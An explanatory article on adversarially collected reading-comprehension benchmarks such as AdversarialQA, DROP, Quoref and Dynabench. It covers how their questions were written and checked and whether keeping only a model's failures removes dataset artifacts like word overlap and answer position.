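# Adversarially written question-answering benchmarks, and whether they remove the artifacts they target

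## What are artifacts in a reading-comprehension benchmark, and why write questions against a model?

An adversarially written benchmark tests question-answering models on reading questions that people wrote while trying to defeat one such model. The standard example is AdversarialQA. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) collected the benchmark's 36,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, accepting a question only if a model running in the writer's interface failed to answer it. By then, several studies had found that models could do well on existing tests through surface cues, such as words shared by the question and the passage. A question that defeats a model reliant on such cues should in principle require more than the cues, but whether it does depends on what they are and how one detects them.

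The task here is extractive question answering, in which a model receives a passage and a question and answers by marking a span of words in the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which was for years the usual test of this skill. The paper illustrates the task with a passage about precipitation, which describes water vapor that condenses and "falls under gravity". The correct answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity".

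Two scores measure success. Exact match (EM) gives credit only if the marked span equals a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and a model marks "movement of the monsoon trough". EM is 0. For F1, the model marked four words that count, of which two are right, so precision is 2/4. It found both words of the reference, so recall is 2/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

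F1 = 2 × (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

If a question has several reference answers, the response is scored against the one it matches best. Papers usually multiply both scores by 100. People scored 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on SQuAD's original test set, and most of their misses were like the monsoon example rather than real disagreements about the answer.

### How SQuAD's questions came about

Rajpurkar and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. For each paragraph, a worker wrote up to five questions in about four minutes and highlighted the answers. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs.

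The workers could see the passage while they wrote their questions. (Natural Questions, a later dataset, limited this exposure by collecting the questions first.) Someone who has just picked an answer out of a sentence will tend to turn that sentence into a question. Rajpurkar and colleagues evidently foresaw the problem, because they displayed a reminder to avoid the paragraph's wording and disabled copy-and-paste. These measures only partly worked. One worker asked what the Rankine cycle is "sometimes called", where the passage has "sometimes referred to as", which changed the verb but left nearly everything else to match. A simple statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built as a first attempt reached only 51.0 F1, but it found the right sentence 79.3% of the time.

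Word overlap of this sort is an artifact, which is a regularity that comes from how people made the dataset and lets a model predict the answer without the skill being tested. A shortcut is a rule a model uses to exploit an artifact, such as "choose the sentence that shares the most words with the question". The distinction matters because a dataset can contain an artifact that a given model doesn't use.

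Another shortcut is to match the answer type to the question word. A "when" question calls for a date, so if the passage contains only one date, a model can answer by picking it. A model can also combine answer type with word overlap. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) gives the example of a question about when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first mentions building activity in palaces and churches generally, and a later sentence lists examples with their dates. A reader has to connect the two sentences, but a rule that looks for a date close to the words "St. Kazimierz Church" finds 1688–1692 from the later sentence alone.

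A model can also rely on where answers tend to appear. In SQuAD's training set, 28,263 of 87,599 answers are in the first sentence of the passage, so a model can guess fairly well by looking there first. In some datasets, a model can answer from the question or the passage alone, so the test hardly measures reading comprehension.

### What the studies of 2017 to 2020 found

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested reliance on word overlap by adding a sentence to each passage. Their program took a SQuAD question, replaced some of its words with antonyms or related words, supplied a fake answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. For example, a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became a statement that "the NBC division of Central Park" handles foreign television distribution.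 Crowdworkers fixed the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the correct answer. The remaining sentence, which shared many words with the question but did not answer it, went at the end of the passage.

When Jia and Liang added a sentence to the passages for 1,000 SQuAD questions, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models they examined closely, the wrong answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of failures. The 36.4 is a worst case, because for each question the procedure tried up to five approved sentences and kept the most damaging. When they instead picked one sentence at random, without access to the model, the sixteen models scored between 30.4 and 56.0. Human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentences.

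The models of 2016 and 2017 were bad at telling a sentence that answers a question from one that merely resembles it, but this doesn't establish how many ordinary SQuAD questions a model can still get right. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) examined a similar question across twelve datasets in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* For SQuAD, they shortened the questions they gave to BiDAF, a neural reading model from 2016. BiDAF scored 77.2 F1 with whole questions, which average about twelve words. It scored 44.6 with only the first four words, 25.0 with two, and 14.9 with one. They also found that 76.3% of the answers were in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. For those questions, deleting all the other sentences from the passage raised BiDAF's F1 from 80.6 to 82.8.

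Sugawara and colleagues then defined a question as hard if BiDAF scored zero when given only its first two words and the answer lay outside the passage sentence most similar to it. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions qualified, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2. Some of the drop probably comes from the definition, which selects questions partly by BiDAF's own failures. Some of it reflects ambiguous questions, which annotators found in four of 30 sampled hard questions and one of 30 easy ones. Still, as one would expect, word matching alone was enough for fewer of the valid hard questions (21.7%) than of the valid easy ones (59.1%).

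SQuAD did much better in tests with partial inputs. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on data with either the questions or the passages scrambled. On one of the bAbI tasks, a suite of synthetic reading problems, a model with only the question reached 91% accuracy, against 93% with the full input. On the Children's Book Test, where the task is to fill a gap in a sentence from a story, a question-only model did better on missing verbs than the same model with the story (55.7% against 52.5%). On SQuAD, QANet, a strong model at the time, scored 79.1 F1 with the full input, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. The 4.0 is not very informative, because a model that must mark a span in the passage can't do much when the text around the candidate answers is gibberish. The 14.8 is better evidence that a model needs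 the question to do well on SQuAD.

Models readily learn to use an answer's position as a cue when the training data is heavily skewed. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a pre-trained language model that had by then overtaken BiDAF, only on SQuAD questions with answers in the first sentence. It scored 37.48 F1 on the ordinary development set, compared with 85.06 when trained on a random sample of the same size. The model trained on the skewed data scored 85.81 on questions with first-sentence answers and 12.12 on the rest. When they trained BERT on all of SQuAD, the two scores were nearly the same (88.68 and 88.61), so the experiment does not show that models trained on normal SQuAD depend on position.

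*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) later confirmed the first half of this. They trained models on questions that could be answered by position, word matching or type matching alone, then tested them on questions where only one of the three worked. The models had learned position most readily.

### Two ways to measure an artifact

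Kaushik and Lipton's method is the partial-input baseline, which gives a model only part of the input. If the model scores above chance, that part contains cues to the answer. The method's main advantage is that researchers don't have to guess the cue in advance. But it can't detect word overlap between a question and a passage, because measuring overlap requires both. A dataset can therefore pass every partial-input test and still be full of word overlap, and SQuAD appears to be such a dataset. Shinoda and colleagues add that the results vary with the choice of model and the random seed.

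The alternative is to write down a rule for a particular shortcut and split the test set into questions that the rule can solve and questions that it can't. Shinoda and colleagues, for instance, count a question as solvable by word matching if its answer lies in the sentence with the longest run of words in common with the question. Shortcut reliance is then the relative fall in a model's accuracy from the solvable questions to the others. The EM scores that Sugawara and colleagues and Ko and colleagues published are enough to work it out for three cases:

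| Model and shortcut | EM, shortcut works | EM, shortcut fails | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, most similar sentence | 71.4 | 56.6 | 21% |
| BERT trained on first-sentence answers only, position | 77.1 | 7.1 | 91% |
| BERT trained on all of SQuAD, position | 81.6 | 81.2 | 0.4% |

A gap like BiDAF's 21% may partly reflect difficulty rather than shortcut use, because the questions on the lower-scoring side of the split may be harder. To check for this, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, also scored human annotators on the same split. They measured the gap as a difference in EM rather than a relative fall. For each cue, they computed a number per question, such as the distance between the answer and the nearest question word, and split the questions at the cut-off that produced the widest gap. They then scored many random samples from each side and counted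 only the distance between the two confidence intervals. Of seven cues, only answer length also had much effect on people's scores, and most models were about as sensitive to it as people were. Mikula and colleagues warn that a model can shrink its gap just by getting worse at the easy questions, so the gap needs to be reported alongside the scores. The method is also limited to cues that researchers have thought to test.

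*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) applied the split to ten models trained on SQuAD, including five of the most downloaded on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Averaged over five shortcuts, accuracy was 3.6% to 7.2% lower where the shortcut failed, and an older BERT model had the largest drop. Among the shortcuts, answer length, the cue that people share with models, caused the largest drops. These are small models built for marking spans, so the results are weak evidence about large general-purpose ones. Mikula and colleagues had tested two early general-purpose models. Flan-T5, whose training included SQuAD, came close to the human level on average, but T0, which had not seen SQuAD in training, was more affected than the models trained on it.

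### Perturbing, filtering or writing

Once the cues were known, dataset builders had roughly three options, and the literature attaches the word "adversarial" to all of them.

Jia and Liang used automatic perturbation, in which a program alters existing test items (in their case with some human clean-up). This takes little effort and isolates one weakness, but a model can learn how the items were altered. When they retrained BiDAF on passages with added sentences, its F1 on the altered test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the front of the passage and changed the stock of fake answers. On this new test, the retrained model scored 39.2 and the original model 34.3. The retrained model seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and reject fake answers from the original stock.

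Adversarial filtering automatically removes existing material that is easy for a model. *SWAG* (2018) introduced the technique for a multiple-choice test of common sense, using a committee of models to detect giveaways. Its successor, *HellaSwag* (2019), explains that the procedure repeatedly divides the data at random into training and test portions, so that the finished set is hard however it is split. Jia and Liang aimed instead to build a separate, hostile test set. The original filter needed a surplus of generated material and a newly trained model in every round. *WinoGrande* (2019) replaced it with a lighter version called AFLite, which computes a numerical representation of each item once and filters on that. According to *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), AFLite can remove examples with artifacts that nobody has identified. Sugawara and colleagues were warier of filtering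 in general, and declined to publish their hard questions as a new benchmark because the selection might create new biases.

In adversarial collection, people write questions while seeing the answers of a model, called the adversary. They either earn a reward for questions it gets wrong or may submit only those. SQuAD was collected the standard way, without a model. Its writers knew to avoid the passage's words, but they couldn't tell whether a question that did so was still easy. With an adversary, writers see this at once, and if one trick fails they can try another, which Jia and Liang's program could not do. Bartolo and colleagues give this feedback as their reason for preferring live writing to filtering. They trained their adversaries on SQuAD partly because it had done well in Kaushik and Lipton's tests, so the cues left for their writers to defeat were mostly the kind that link a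 question to its passage.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a paper on people and computers answering questions together, attributes the saturation of SQuAD-type tests to superficial patterns. It still treats distractor sentences and human-written attacks as separate ways of exposing the problem.

The names of two datasets are easily confused. Jia and Liang's altered data, usually called "Adversarial SQuAD" or "AddSent", pairs old SQuAD questions with passages that have an extra sentence. AdversarialQA pairs new questions with unaltered passages. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022) list them as separate datasets in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, but they are confused in other papers. Mikula and colleagues credit AdversarialQA to Bartolo's team in one place and to Jia and Liang in another. Štefánik and colleagues credit it to Jia and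 Liang, and say that a 2019 experiment used it, a year before it existed. Both teams also train models on AdversarialQA, and there they almost certainly mean the 2020 dataset, since Jia and Liang built theirs for testing.

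## How are adversarial questions written and checked?

Bartolo and colleagues built AdversarialQA by adding a model to SQuAD's procedure as an adversary. A crowdworker saw a random passage from SQuAD, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. The interface sent the passage and question to the model, which marked its own answer. A program then computed the F1 score between the two answers. If F1 was above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct, and the worker had to change the question or write a new one. Otherwise, the question went on to later checks.

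The program compares the adversary's answer with the worker's, so at this stage nobody has checked whether the worker's answer is correct. The instructions tried to prevent the most obvious problems by requiring workers to ask about the passage's content rather than its layout, to highlight the shortest span that answered the question, and to ask only questions with a single valid answer in the passage. The last rule matters more when there is an adversary, because a worker with two acceptable answers could win by highlighting whichever one the adversary had not marked. As in SQuAD, workers read a reminder to avoid the passage's wording, here with a warning that the AI "is quite smart".

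### Why the threshold is not an exact match

In an example from Bartolo and colleagues, a worker highlights "New York" and the adversary marks "New York City". Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8. This is well above the 40% threshold, so the adversary wins, as it should. Under an exact-match (EM) rule, the score would be 0 and the question would have entered the dataset as one that the model failed. Workers could then have beaten any model by trimming or padding their answers.

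A 40% threshold still produces errors in both directions. One AdversarialQA passage dates a Kenyan referendum to 4 August 2010 and the promulgation of the new constitution to 27 August 2010. If a question asks for one date and the adversary marks the other, two of the three words match and F1 is 0.67, so the worker has to try again even though the adversary is wrong. Conversely, if the answer is a single word and the adversary marks four words that include it, F1 is exactly 0.4, which is not above the threshold, so the worker wins.

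Wrongly accepting a question is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the question ends up in the benchmark instead of only wasting the worker's time. On the test sets, the original adversaries scored 0 EM but between 5.3 and 5.9 F1. Since no accepted question can score above 40% F1, the adversary's answer must have shared at least one word with the worker's in more than an eighth of the questions. Many of those overlaps are probably trivial, but some of the adversaries' answers may have been acceptable and just longer or shorter than the worker's.

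### The three adversaries

Bartolo and colleagues ran the procedure once each with BiDAF, the large version of BERT, and the large version of RoBERTa, a more heavily trained successor to BERT.

| | D(BiDAF) | D(BERT) | D(RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's EM / F1 on SQuAD | 65.5 / 77.5 | 82.7 / 90.3 | 86.9 / 93.6 |
| Fooling rate | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Mean time per task | 9 min 12 s | 12 min 2 s | 11 min 26 s |
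| Development and test questions that passed validation | 87.95% | 85.41% | 82.63% |

The fooling rate fell only slightly as the adversary models improved. RoBERTa missed the exact answer to only 13% of SQuAD's questions, but workers who could see its answers wrote questions that beat it 44% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the two figures use different criteria and some of the 44% are workers' own errors. Even so, live feedback evidently made it much easier to find questions that RoBERTa got wrong.

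Bartolo and colleagues paid $2.00 per task for up to five model-fooling questions about one passage. They ideally wanted at least three but accepted fewer, particularly for short passages. At the average fooling rates, five such questions would take about eight attempts against BiDAF and eleven against RoBERTa. The payment was the same for every adversary, so the mean times imply pay of about $13 an hour against BiDAF and $10 against BERT.

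Each part of AdversarialQA has 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions. Training, screening, writing and validation together cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per published question. The training passages come from SQuAD's training set. The development and test passages each come from half of SQuAD's development set, split by article, because SQuAD's official test set is not public. No test passage therefore appears in AdversarialQA's training data. However, the adversary models had already been trained on SQuAD's questions about many of the training passages.

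### What got past them

Sample questions on the AdversarialQA website give an idea of how workers beat the models. In D(BiDAF), a passage about Martin Luther's marriage quotes a letter in which he wrote that "the Lord has plunged me into marriage". The question is "In a letter who did Luther credit for his union with Katharina?" and the answer is "the Lord". The sentence with the answer contains neither "Luther" nor "Katharina", while the sentences before and after it contain both, so matching words to the question leads away from the answer.

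A passage in D(BERT) describes the launch of a digital television service by the British broadcaster BSkyB. One question about it is "Which had more channels, Sky's digital service, or analogue?" The passage never compares the two directly, so the reader has to infer the answer from the "increased number of channels" listed among the digital service's selling points.

The example from D(RoBERTa) is about the painter Tamara de Lempicka: "Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry?" The passage mentions her marriage to Tadeusz Łempicki in one sentence and Art Deco in the next. Most of the question's distinctive words come from the second sentence, but the answer is in the first.

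Some samples are less impressive. D(BiDAF) includes "What was Katharina's last name?", which a person would find trivial. A question in D(BERT) refers to Kenya's proposed constitution as "a radical divergence from the previous set of guidelines for a country". A worker who has to beat the model can use either obscure wording or a question that requires careful reading.

### Screening the workers and checking the answers

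Bartolo and colleagues admitted only workers in Canada, the UK or the US who had completed at least 1,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk and had an approval rate above 98%. They also tried requiring Mechanical Turk's "Master" status, but this made no substantial difference to quality and cut the rate of work by nearly 90%.

Applicants then went through a training exercise. They wrote questions for two given answers, highlighted answers to two given questions, wrote one complete question-answer pair, and did a full task against BiDAF. The researchers reviewed the results by hand. Of 1,386 people who finished the exercise, 752 qualified.

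Spot checks continued after that. For a worker who had completed *n* tasks, the researchers reviewed 5 × log₁₀(*n*) + 1 of them, rounded down. The share reviewed therefore fell as workers completed more tasks, from 6 out of 10 to 11 out of 100 and 16 out of 1,000. The researchers disqualified 99 workers whose success rate fell below 80% and threw out everything they had written.

Adversarial collection needs such checks more than standard collection does, because it selects for workers' mistakes. If a worker highlights the wrong answer and the adversary gives the right one, the answers differ and the program accepts the question. Suppose workers highlight a wrong answer in five of every 100 questions they write, and the adversary's answer differs from theirs each time. At a fooling rate of 44%, the program accepts 44 of the 100 questions, including those five, so the error rate rises from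 5% to 11%.

For the development and test sets, Bartolo and colleagues gave every question to at least three other workers. They kept a question if at least one of these workers marked an answer that matched the original. If fewer than half of a writer's questions passed, they discarded all of that writer's work. The 10,000 training questions in each part were only spot-checked, so they probably contain more errors.

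Requiring only one of three validators to match the original answer is lenient, but less so than it sounds, because a randomly chosen validator gave exactly that answer only about 60% of the time. A question can fail because its original answer is wrong or because three hurried validators found it too hard, and the procedure can't distinguish the two. The pass rate fell from 88% for D(BiDAF) to 83% for D(RoBERTa), which could mean harder questions, more flawed ones or both. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that they must have discarded some valid questions. Their main aim was to make the three parts comparable.

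### Restricting what writers may ask

AdversarialQA's question writers could ask about anything in the passage. Two datasets from the previous year had also used an adversary, but their writers were instructed to test a particular skill.

The questions in *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) are meant to require a reader to add, subtract, count, sort or compare. In one example, a painting sold for $16.3 million against a high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference. BiDAF, the adversary model, answered "$16.3 million".

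DROP uses Wikipedia passages selected for having many numbers, most of which turned out to be history or summaries of American football games. Workers saw example questions from five categories, then wrote at least twelve questions, with five passages to choose from. The interface accepted only questions that the BiDAF model got wrong. The answer could be a number, a date, or a span from the passage or the question. Workers were paid $5 for a task of up to half an hour. The 96,567 questions cost $60,000 including validation, or about 62 cents each.

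BiDAF was an odd choice of adversary for DROP. It can only select a span from the passage, and 45% of DROP's training questions have answers that don't appear there. BiDAF was certain to get these wrong, so it had no influence on which of them entered the dataset. Their difficulty comes from the instructions given to workers. BiDAF was also not a leading model by 2019, but Dua and colleagues chose it because it was the easiest to run as a live service.

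To validate its questions, DROP collected at least two more answers to every development and test question. Workers marked only 0.7% of the questions as invalid, a far smaller share than failed in AdversarialQA. But the standards differ, since a DROP question failed if a worker rejected it, while an AdversarialQA question failed if nobody could reproduce its answer.

*Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) focuses on coreference, in which different expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Workers looked for two or more such expressions in a paragraph and wrote questions that depended on connecting them. In one example they were shown, the question is whose pyramid was built in North Saqqara. The passage says that "Unas built his pyramid" there, so the reader has to connect "his" with Unas.

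The adversary was the smaller version of BERT, trained on SQuAD. Dasigi and colleagues chose it because it was the most effective model that could answer fast enough for a waiting worker. It was not especially good at coreference, but it could follow obvious word cues, so they used it to stop workers from writing questions that those cues would answer. They told workers to treat any question the model could answer as too easy. They also warned that the AI getting a question wrong "does not necessarily mean that it is good", a caution that applies to every dataset made this way.

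Quoref also relied on far fewer people. A two-stage selection left 21 workers, who earned $7 for every ten questions. Ten questions typically took 20 minutes, so the hourly rate was about twice DROP's. The workers wrote more than 24,000 questions about 4,700 paragraphs. Dasigi and colleagues read a random sample of 100 questions and found that 78 could not be answered without resolving coreference. One of the others could be, because the question was which city was bombed and the paragraph mentioned only one city. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) later found that a high score on Quoref may not show that a model can resolve coreference.

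Restricting the questions lets a benchmark's builders know what each one is supposed to test and read a sample to see whether it does. AdversarialQA can't be checked this way, because its question writers were asked only to beat the adversary. Bartolo and colleagues object that restrictions limit what can be learned from the adversary. DROP, for example, prescribes the types of answer, and Quoref targets a weakness that researchers already knew about. The objection is good if the purpose is to find out which cues a model uses, but weaker if the purpose is to measure coreference or arithmetic.

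### Repeated rounds and expert writers

The models that people wrote questions against in AdversarialQA stayed the same throughout. Dataset builders can instead train a new model on the collected questions and ask people to beat that model next. Adversarial NLI, a 2020 dataset in which models judge whether one statement follows from another, went through three such rounds.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a public platform. Anyone with a browser could try to fool a current model on one of four tasks: question answering, inference between statements, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Writers saw the model's confidence and could inspect which words had influenced its answer. They could also explain why they thought it had failed, and other people then checked the examples. AdversarialQA served as the first round for question answering. In the second,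 writers tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on both SQuAD and AdversarialQA.

The case for repeated rounds is that a trick stops working once the model has learned to handle it, which forces writers to look for something else. A fixed benchmark also loses its value when models master it, while a new round can begin with the model that did so. Kiela and colleagues discuss several objections:

- Progress might go in circles if a new model forgets what earlier rounds taught it. They recommend testing on all rounds, and on good fixed tests as well.
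- Scores from different rounds are not comparable. They reply that machine translation researchers have long managed with a new test set every year.
- It is expensive. A validated example cost about $1.00 in Adversarial NLI, against $0.50 and $0.64 in two standard datasets for the same task. They bet that adversarial data will stay useful for longer.

Each successful question is likely to take more attempts with every round, because better models are harder to fool. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, fewer than one in ten of the crowdworkers' attempts produced a confirmed model error.

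The main argument for using expert writers is that they should fool models more often than crowdworkers do. Kiela and colleagues, who wanted to put linguists "center stage", predicted a much higher rate but left the effect of expertise to future research. For the hate speech task, they hired and trained analysts, because judging such material is hard, and gave them feedback throughout. Over four rounds, 43.9% of the examples were confirmed model errors, the highest figure of the four tasks. This isn't good evidence that expertise helps, because the tasks also differed in their models and interfaces.

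Using a few experts also has a drawback, because their habits can become artifacts. In Kiela and colleagues' last three rounds, the analysts copied about half their entries and changed each copy just enough to reverse the correct label, partly so that the model would not overfit to a small group of writers. Quoref's use of 21 selected crowdworkers is a compromise between the two approaches and carries a similar risk.

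### Paying a bonus instead of requiring success

Questions that beat the adversary become harder to write as models improve. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) let workers submit any valid question and paid a bonus for each one that beat the adversary. Their adversary was ELECTRA, a newer pre-trained model, which they trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and computer-generated questions. It was the best model on Dynabench's question-answering leaderboard at the time. They excluded passages that shared any run of eight words with SQuAD, so that the adversary would not have seen the text before. Three people checked every question, including those meant for training.

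The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the task, which allows a direct comparison with standard collection. With the bonus, the median question took only slightly longer, at 61.5 seconds against 57.2 without an adversary. The adversary was confirmed to have failed on only 1.86% of the questions, compared with 0.63% in standard collection. At that rate, a worker who was required to beat the adversary would need more than fifty attempts for each accepted question, though a requirement might also make people try harder.

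A bonus therefore suits training data better than test data. Workers don't get stuck, and the dataset keeps questions the model can answer as well as those it can't. But a test set is barely adversarial if the adversary model answers 98% of its questions correctly.

### Suggesting questions to the writers

To help workers fool the model more often, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues added a second model, called a generative annotation assistant, that proposes questions. The worker highlights an answer, presses a button and receives a question, which they can accept, edit or replace. The assistant was BART, a text-generating model, trained on questions from SQuAD, AdversarialQA or both.

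They tried three ways of choosing which suggestions to show first: those the assistant rated most probable, those the adversary answered worst ("hard" in the table), and those on which the adversary's confidence was lowest. In some versions the assistant also suggested the answer. Including the two baselines, there were twenty settings, each with 2,000 validated questions. The table shows six of them, and its last column gives the working time per confirmed failure.

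| Setting | Median time per question | Confirmed failures | Time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard collection | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 192 min |
| Standard, with probable suggestions | 37.5 s | 0.62% | 145 min |
| Standard, with hard suggestions | 55.6 s | 4.02% | 29 min |
| Bonus for beating the adversary | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 81 min |
| Bonus, with hard suggestions | 63.9 s | 6.30% | 21 min |
| Bonus, with hard suggestions and suggested answers | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 11 min |

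The assistant was trained only on SQuAD in the two standard settings with suggestions, and on AdversarialQA in the two bonus settings with suggestions.

Workers who received hard suggestions in standard collection, with no adversary to beat, produced twice as many failures as workers who had the bonus but no suggestions. Combining the bonus with hard suggestions and suggested answers cut the time per failure from 81 minutes to 11. Probable suggestions saved time in standard collection but didn't make the questions harder for the adversary.

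The disadvantage is that the questions may become similar. When the program supplies both question and answer, the worker's job is close to checking, as Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues acknowledge, although workers could still rewrite everything. In all settings, workers asked for fewer than one suggestion per question on average, so they must have written some questions unaided. A higher rate of failures does not show that the data are more diverse, although the researchers treat it as an indicator of diversity. A program that kept exploiting one weakness would also raise the rate.

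### What became of Dynabench

Facebook launched Dynabench in September 2020 and a year later let anyone set up a task on it (Facebook AI, 2021). The company then handed the platform over to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its hardware benchmarks, and a notice in Facebook Research's *Dynabench* code repository now directs contributors to MLCommons. When MLCommons announced the takeover, the platform had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 contributed examples.

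Dynabench's purpose broadened after that. By 2023, according to Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*, it was hosting the leaderboards of DataPerf, a series of contests on dataset quality. In one contest, participants had to decide which training data to buy based on limited information. MLCommons later merged the two projects into one working group, with Max Bartolo as one of its chairs.

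It is unclear whether Dynabench was still collecting adversarial questions in 2026, though MLCommons does not appear to have announced its closure. In July 2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still listed adversarial data collection among the group's interests. The group planned to add three tasks a year to Dynabench and adapt it for experiments with large language models, but it was still looking for sustainable funding. Meta AI's *DynaBench* page still had an invitation to write examples in July 2026, but this is weak evidence that anyone was doing so.

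## Why might keeping only a model's failures remove a shortcut, and why might it not?

Adversarial collection keeps only the questions that a chosen model, the adversary, gets wrong. Suppose the adversary picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question. It goes wrong whenever the answer lies elsewhere, so keeping only its failures removes most of the questions that word matching can solve, and other models can no longer score well by matching words. Nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance, because the adversary's mistakes show where the shortcut fails. How well this works depends on why the adversary got each question right or wrong.

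### An illustrative calculation

Suppose people write 1,000 questions, and a word-overlap shortcut solves 700 of them. The adversary model follows the shortcut 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it reads the passage and answers correctly half the time.

On the 700 questions, the adversary fails only when it reads the passage and misreads it, which happens 20% × 50% = 10% of the time, or on 70 questions. On the other 300, it fails when it follows the shortcut (80%) or misreads the passage (10%), for a total of 270 questions. The benchmark keeps these 340 questions, and the shortcut solves 70 of them, or about 21%, compared with 70% before.

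The result changes a lot with the adversary's dependence on the shortcut:

| How often the adversary follows the shortcut | Questions kept | Share the shortcut solves |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 500 | 70% |
| 50% | 400 | 44% |
| 80% | 340 | 21% |
| 95% | 310 | 6% |

In the first row, the adversary fails on half the questions, but the artifact is no weaker. Bartolo and colleagues point out that SQuAD is a limiting case of their method, in which the adversary always fails and every question is therefore kept.

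The result also depends on how well the adversary reads. Suppose it follows the shortcut 80% of the time and otherwise reads correctly 90% of the time. It then fails on 14 of the 700 questions the shortcut gets right and 246 of the 300 it gets wrong, so the share of kept questions that the shortcut answers correctly falls to 5%. A model that reads poorly fails for many other reasons, so its failures look more like the original questions. Bartolo and colleagues therefore expect the method to be most useful on mature datasets, where models already outscore people.

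### When avoiding the overlap becomes a cue

Whether 21% is low enough, or too low, depends on the accuracy of random guessing. In a five-sentence passage, a randomly chosen sentence contains the answer 20% of the time, so the overlapping sentence is now hardly more or less likely to contain it than any other.

But suppose a question asks for a date and the passage has two, one of them in the sentence that overlaps with the question. If that date is right only 21% of the time, the other is right 79% of the time, so a model could learn to choose the date outside the overlapping sentence. This reversed shortcut would be more reliable than the original, which worked on 70% of questions. It helps less when there are more candidates. Even if the overlapping sentence held the answer only 6% of the time, ruling out that one sentence of five would raise the accuracy of a random guess only from 20%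 to about 24%.

If a benchmark keeps only the questions that the adversary model gets wrong, word overlap with the question can become a sign that a sentence does not contain the answer, and a model that still prefers the overlapping sentence can score below chance. To make overlap uninformative, the benchmark's builders would have to keep some questions that the adversary answers correctly, as happens when they pay question writers a bonus for beating it instead of requiring them to.

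### Shortcuts the adversary does not use

Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 questions have answers in the first sentence, which is close to SQuAD's proportion, and that answer position is unrelated to word overlap. Then 210 of these questions are among the 700 and 90 are among the 300. An adversary that ignores position fails on 21 of the 210 and 81 of the 90, so 102 of the 340 questions kept have answers in the first sentence, which is still 30%.

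If the two cues are related, selecting against one can strengthen the other. Suppose the 300 first-sentence answers are split evenly, with 150 among the questions that overlap solves and 150 among those it doesn't. The adversary fails on 15 of the first group and 135 of the second. Keeping only the questions it fails on then raises the share of first-sentence answers from 30% to 44%.

A cue that nobody targeted can survive a benchmark revision, as happened recently with TruthfulQA, although that revision did not use adversarial collection. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In its multiple-choice version, a model could find the right answer by looking for the odd one out, so the revision reduced the choice to one correct and one incorrect answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) then trained a simple classifier on six surface features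 of the answers, such as length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where chance is 50%. Negation contributed most. They caution that some of this accuracy may come from the subject matter, because the right response to a misconception is often a denial.

### What changes when people rewrite questions

The adversary described so far acts as a filter. It can change the proportions of different kinds of questions, but it can't produce a kind that nobody wrote. AdversarialQA's writers could also reword a question that failed to fool the model.

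Suppose writers notice that the adversary relies on matching words and start to avoid them, so that the shortcut solves only 300 of their next 1,000 drafts. The same adversary fails on 30 of these and on 630 of the other 700. The benchmark keeps those 660 questions, and the shortcut solves under 5% of them. Avoiding matching words suppresses the shortcut more than filtering alone does and discards fewer questions, but it also makes a reversed cue more likely. AdversarialQA's workers already had instructions in the interface to avoid the passage's words, so the adversary may not be responsible for all of a fall in word overlap.

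Rewording a question also affects some cues more than others. It can change word overlap, but the answer's position and length stay the same if the writer changes only the phrasing.

A writer who finds a trick that fools the model has an incentive to reuse it, especially when paid per success. For example, one question in D(BERT) asks whether a broadcaster's digital or analogue service had more channels. If half of a benchmark's questions took this form, a model could get about half of those right by picking one of the two options at random. Writers may already be reusing comparisons on a small scale. Comparisons made up 11% of the questions that Bartolo and colleagues sampled from D(BiDAF), against 1% and 3% for the other two parts, probably because BiDAF was especially bad at them.

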